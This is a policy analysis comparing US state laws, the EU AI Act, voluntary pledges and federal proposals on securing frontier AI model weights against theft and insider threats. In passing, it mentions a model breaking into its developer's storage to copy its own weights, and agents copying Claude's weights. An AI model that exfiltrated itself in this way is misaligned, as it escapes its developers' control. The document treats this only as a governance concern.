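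The audit also starts in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that it has no equivalent in California or New York. Every year the company must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest and provide the unredacted documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. This makes the audit close to the confidential inspection that the voluntary commitments lacked. The auditor reports any material departures from the act's requirements and assesses the company's internal controls, and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

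### When a company must report a theft

All three state laws define a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must then report it within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties also cover developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, although California's penalties apply only to those above it.

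Under SB 53, a company could have the complete weights of its best model stolen and not have to report the theft itself to the state. If Cathedral's agents had copied Claude's weights in October 2026, the act would have required Anthropic to report it only if someone had died or been hurt as a result. That connection could take months to appear and would be hard to prove, because a thief can run the copy in private. Any required report would therefore come after the harm, when a warning is less useful.

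Lawmakers had some reason to narrow the duty, because "unauthorised access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and a regulator who received thousands of such reports might miss a serious one. But lawmakers could have excluded trivial cases without excluding completed thefts. The earlier version of the New York bill roughly did this by requiring a report within 72 hours if a theft provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

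### The European Union's general standard

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty does not mention weights or insiders. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, a passage that guides interpretation but imposes no duty, extends the protection to the model's entire lifecycle. It also lists model theft as one of the dangers and securing weights as one of the remedies.

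The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the practical detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still provide adequate protection and show in some other way that it does.

A company that signs sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand, and adopts measures to meet it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased model parameters (another name for weights) and protection against insider threats among those measures. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art. The Code exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably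 because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The Security Goal requires a company to state which attackers it aims to defend against, which the White House text did not. The company still chooses the attackers, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can decide that the choice was inadequate. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

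The EU's reporting rules are also broader. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code counts the exfiltration of weights as such a breach even if no one has been hurt.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act |
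|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training calculations, with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Weights and insiders | Framework must describe protection from "internal or external parties" | Same, "in detail" | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | "Adequate" cybersecurity; the voluntary Code covers both |
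| Reporting a theft | 15 days, only after death or injury | 72 hours, only after death or injury | 72 hours, only after death or injury | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; 5 days for a serious breach under the Code |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty for the main duty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
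| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### A dropped security rule

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion publishes a framework promising that two administrators must approve every copy of its unreleased weights. After engineers complain that this slows them down, the company drops the rule but leaves the framework on its website unchanged, and nobody steals anything.

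The company has probably not broken the 2023 White House pledge, because the pledge does not mention two-person approval and the company can point to its remaining safeguards. If it had also signed the Seoul commitments, it would have broken its promise to publish changes to its approach. Neither pledge carries a penalty, although general laws against deceiving customers or investors might apply.

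Under SB 53, a company whose framework requires more than one approval to copy weights is in breach as soon as someone copies them with only one, because it has failed to comply with its own framework. If it then reports that it follows the framework, it has probably committed a second violation, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Quietly deleting the rule from its website would not solve the problem, because the company must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Its lawyers could argue about whether one rule is material.

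The attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, equal to 0.05% of this company's annual revenue. The total could be higher because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws do not clearly limit how many violations authorities can pursue in a day. The company might worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

However, the attorney general must first learn of the violation, most likely from an employee, because SB 53 does not require audits. The act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, which probably covers a security engineer who noticed the change. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In Illinois from 2028, an auditor would have to describe the broken rule in a report if the departure was material, so the violation would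 be less likely to go undetected.

Under the EU Act, dropping the two-person approval rule would be a breach only if the AI Office judged the remaining protection inadequate. If hardware still limited how fast data could leave and monitoring still covered every administrator, the company might well comply. If two-person approval had been the only real obstacle to a rogue administrator, the company would probably be in breach and face a maximum fine of about $60 million. A company that had signed the Code would also have agreed to send the AI Office any update to its framework within five business days.

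### A weak plan, faithfully followed

The company in this example could have complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a one-paragraph justification on its website. The act requires a justification for a material change but doesn't require the justification to be good. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard, days before the standard applied. That change would have been lawful under the act if Anthropic had published its reasons.

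A company that promised two-person approval and then dropped it would face a penalty that a rival could avoid by never making the promise. If the rival's framework restricts weights to a list of authorised staff and calls for a yearly review of that list, and the rival does both, it may well comply, even though its defences would fall short of RAND's SL3. A duty to publish a framework and follow it therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks modest and vague. An Illinois audit would not fully correct this, because it tests compliance with the act, which mostly means compliance with the company's own plan.

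Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar criticism. The advocacy group preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, because that version required reasonable cybersecurity protections and gave the state recourse against companies that failed to provide them. New York has since abandoned that version. The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards.

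Publish-and-follow still has advantages. It lets courts enforce statements that companies could once ignore, and it lets customers, journalists and competitors compare frameworks. It also spares legislatures from prescribing measures for the upper security levels, on which RAND's experts disagreed. But the experts agreed on the basics, so this is a poor argument against requiring those.

### Enforcement so far

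These laws are too new to have much of a record. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish anonymised summaries of them every year, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In the EU, the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Those powers include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

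*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence before regulating more heavily. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify what they say. As of November 2026, several basic choices about implementation still needed attention, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Whether the clause on weights can be enforced will depend largely on how detailed the frameworks must be, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" controls.

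Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For weights, the reporting problem lies in the statute itself, because better administration cannot make a company report a theft that the statute's definition excludes.

The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York acts could both conflict with the order. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override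 them for three years.

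## New pledges and the argument over a federal mandate, 2025 and 2026

If Congress overrides the state laws, it will have to decide whether to put anything stricter in their place. Other American industries that handle dangerous or valuable things have long worked under binding security rules. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how such rules work for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, conducted between January and March 2025.

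### Lessons from other industries

Companies that vouch for their own compliance often do not comply. In the early years of HIPAA, the federal law on health records, the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Pentagon contractors also attested to their own cybersecurity, and audits of a sample in 2019 found failings that included missing multi-factor login, which RAND's scale for securing model weights includes even at SL1, the lowest level. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

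These organisations had a binding duty and still fell short when nobody checked, which is a reason to doubt unaudited promises about weights. The comparison is imperfect because HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, many of them small practices with little security expertise, while frontier developers are few, rich and well staffed. Those developers probably have the basics in place and would be much easier to inspect. HIPAA's enforcement office was down to 60 investigators at one point, far too few to check a million organisations, but the same number would be plenty for a dozen AI companies.

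Inspection can fail too. Some scanning tools that check payment-card security missed known vulnerabilities, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites, and its authority to enforce security rules at those sites lapsed in 2023.

The electricity industry shows how voluntary rules can become mandatory. A blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and led to the creation of an industry body, NERC, to promote reliability. NERC's standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. NERC eventually asked for the power to penalise such companies, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

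AI companies may not follow the same path as electric utilities. A blackout is obvious to the public, but a thief can copy weights without anyone outside the company finding out, so legislators who wait for a comparable failure may never see one. One careless utility can also cut off its neighbours' power. An AI company suffers less directly when someone steals a rival's weights, so it has less reason to lobby for rules that bind them both.

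### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues drew on these cases to describe four ways of governing AI security. Under the most demanding, a law would create an institute in the Commerce Department to set standards, inspect companies, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations if necessary. Alternatively, the government could buy AI only from developers that meet its security requirements, or an industry consortium could certify its members. The last option is self-regulation, with government help such as intelligence about attackers.

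| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments. The researchers could not say which set of rules worked best, because there is too little public data on how secure organisations became under each one. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

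By these ratings, industry certification is better than self-regulation, because it scores higher on security and compliance for the same low burden. The scale is probably too coarse to support that conclusion, since an audit and a public register of certified companies must add some burden. The gap is still interesting because companies could set up a certification scheme now, without waiting for Congress.

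### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Trump administration has so far chosen self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft before the meeting. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended, but their companies did not sign.

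As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, each company should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
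3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

None of the four points mentions model weights, theft or insider threats. The first is about what models might do to others. It would cover a model that broke into its developer's storage and copied its own weights, but not an engineer who did the same. The auditor has to judge "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and could do that thoroughly without checking who can copy the weights.

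The 2023 White House pledge covered model weights, which the new pledge leaves out, and insider threats, but it gave no outsider the right to check compliance. Five of the six companies signed both pledges (xAI signed only the new one), and they could close the gap by asking the outside auditors provided for in the new pledge to test the 2023 promises as well. Even then the public might learn little, because under the four points the auditor reports to the board committee and the company does not have to publish the findings.

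Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The phrase adds no legal duty, though it might make a breach more embarrassing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies accepted that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

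The White House published the first timetable for the commitment on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, while the 2023 pledge included nothing that could be checked so easily. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

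### Federal proposals

Trump opposed federal legislation when he signed the Joint Commitment, and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier ideas for legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) proposes a detailed federal mandate. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had worked on the bipartisan June draft, sponsored the bill, and its text is dated 22 July. It starts from the duty in California's law, requiring a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The clause omits California's reference to "internal or external parties", but an employee's theft would still be an unauthorised transfer.

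The bill goes further than California's law on weight security. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with whatever plan it liked. How much this would help depends on whether the regulations demand particular protections or only a longer description. A third party with no financial interest in the developer would also audit every large developer's compliance each year.

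The bill also counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any theft of them, as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody has been hurt. This avoids the main weakness of the state definitions, though it would cover trivial unauthorised access too.

The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate, which no state law requires. This would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, so it would have a reason to be strict with its clients. However, the bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model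 might pass with mediocre security.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. How much this would protect model weights depends on which provisions Congress copied. The California text would require companies nationwide to publish and follow a plan, but would not require them to report a theft until somebody is hurt. The Illinois text would add an audit requirement.

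*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes more intervention. It would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to legally requiring companies to maintain security controls and have them inspected.

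### Who bears the cost of a theft

Opponents of a mandate usually argue that companies already have every reason to guard their most valuable property. Supporters reply that companies have a reason to prevent their own losses, but a theft also harms other people.

In a hypothetical example, a company could spend $300 million a year on security to cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $4 billion, the spending would save it 5% of that, or $200 million a year on average, so it would decline. If the same theft would cost society $20 billion in total, the spending would save society $1 billion a year on average, so a law requiring it would make society better off.

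The company would pay voluntarily if a theft would cost it more than $6 billion, because 5% of $6 billion is $300 million. This is the argument for self-regulation, and it is plausible for the richest developers. A company worth $600 billion would lose $6 billion if a theft reduced its value by 1%.

But the company's loss depends on who the thief is. A competitor that sold access to a stolen model would take the company's customers. An intelligence agency that quietly used the model to plan cyberattacks might do the developer almost no harm, while doing great damage to others. Companies therefore have the least self-interest in defending against states, which are also the hardest attackers to stop.

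Legislators can make the opposite mistake and require too much security. If another $1 billion a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%, the spending is worthwhile only if a theft would cost society more than $25 billion. At $20 billion, the extra security would waste $200 million a year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what a theft would cost. Mitch and colleagues note that AI, unlike nuclear energy, offers little precedent for how a company's security failure could harm society, so the choice of policy may depend on how dangerous policymakers believe the models to be.

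Legal liability is another way to make companies count other people's losses. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued after the Joint Commitment that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. If the company in the example had to compensate everyone harmed, it would face the full $20 billion and choose to spend the first $300 million a year without an official requiring it. Liability works badly for stolen weights, though, because a victim would struggle to prove that an attacker had used that company's model.

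### Competition at home and abroad

Security slows researchers down, and a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by the wish to move quickly. In 2026, Anthropic similarly argued that some of its expensive safeguards make sense only if competitors adopt them too. It did not conclude that security should be compulsory, and its proposal for legislation contained no security measures. But a rule that binds every developer, of the kind Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set, is the obvious remedy, because it would slow competitors down too.

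Opponents answer that an American law would not bind Chinese companies, which could gain ground while their rivals dealt with inspectors. This is a serious objection to many kinds of AI regulation, but it is less convincing for the security of weights, because a foreign competitor gains more from stealing a model than from delaying its rivals by a few weeks. The objection does apply to security measures that take up a great deal of researchers' time and stop few thieves.

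Supporters of self-regulation can also point out that it has begun to include outside checks. Londono (2026) called the September agreement "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, but added that other questions in governing frontier AI remain unanswered. If the new auditors examine the security of weights, the argument for a mandate will be somewhat weaker, at least for the six companies that signed.

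### Unsettled standards

A mandate has to specify what companies must do, but Mitch and colleagues left detailed controls out of their proposals because standards are still evolving. Companies' published frameworks draw on several standards, including general cybersecurity ones not written for model weights. A law that fixed the details now could encourage companies to satisfy a checklist instead of thinking about how an attacker would get in.

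The chemical industry's rules partly solved this problem. They set out 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and each site proposed its own way of meeting them for the government to review. Regulators can also mix the two approaches. In an example from Mitch and colleagues that suits AI companies well, the rules on access controls are detailed and compulsory, while those on insider threats vary with the size and make-up of the workforce. A law on model weights could require two people to approve every copy but let each company propose how to detect disgruntled employees.

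But flexible rules need expert reviewers. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Inspecting weight security is easier, since an inspector can examine logins, servers and access records without understanding how the model works.

### Small companies and open weights

Strict standards can entrench the largest companies, which already employ security teams. Small healthcare providers, for example, struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA required. Lawmakers usually respond with size thresholds, which limit the requirements to companies that can afford to meet them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to publish a framework would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years.

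Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense, because a company can build a very capable model before it has many customers. California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would not cover a developer that had spent $3 billion and sold little. The federal bill would still not cover a developer that had sold nothing, although its weights might be just as dangerous if stolen.

A security mandate would affect developers of open-weight models less than the wider debate might suggest. The bill's framework clause covers only "nonpublic" weights, so, like the 2023 pledge, it stops applying once a company publishes them. The bill would affect these developers more by listing release as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Open-weight models weaken the case for a strict mandate in one respect, since guarding a model achieves little if anyone can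 download an equally capable one.

### Secrecy and inspection

A regulator that collects security plans from every frontier developer gives spies a new target. Companies can reasonably worry about this even if they trust the regulator's intentions. The FRONTIER Act would require secure submission of assessment reports and a process for protecting trade secrets. Illinois has a simpler precaution, which lets a company require auditors to read sensitive documents on the company's premises.

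Embedded examiners would raise a different problem, because a foreign government could bribe or threaten anyone with full access to a company's facilities and models, just as it could an engineer. Examiners could do most of their work without being able to copy anything. They could watch a test of the controls, read the access logs and ask staff to attempt a forbidden transfer. A law should therefore give them wide rights to observe without letting them move the weights.

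### Defending against states

Even a company willing to spend heavily may be unable to resist a leading intelligence agency on its own. Governments have information about foreign spies and powers to investigate job applicants that private companies lack. Mitch and colleagues suggest that governments share intelligence with AI developers and give them access to government programmes for vetting personnel and testing defences. Vetting would help most against insider threats, because a company's own monitoring may detect a planted employee only after they have caused damage.

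Opponents of a mandate can argue that the government should offer this help before it threatens fines. It would also be unreasonable to punish a company for failing to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, if nobody yet knows how to reach it. But help without obligations reaches only the companies that want it, and a state could steal a capable model from one that declined. The government could instead make its help conditional on meeting a security standard, much as it already requires contractors to show they can protect classified information before they handle it. Still, only a law could reach a developer that wanted neither the help nor government contracts.
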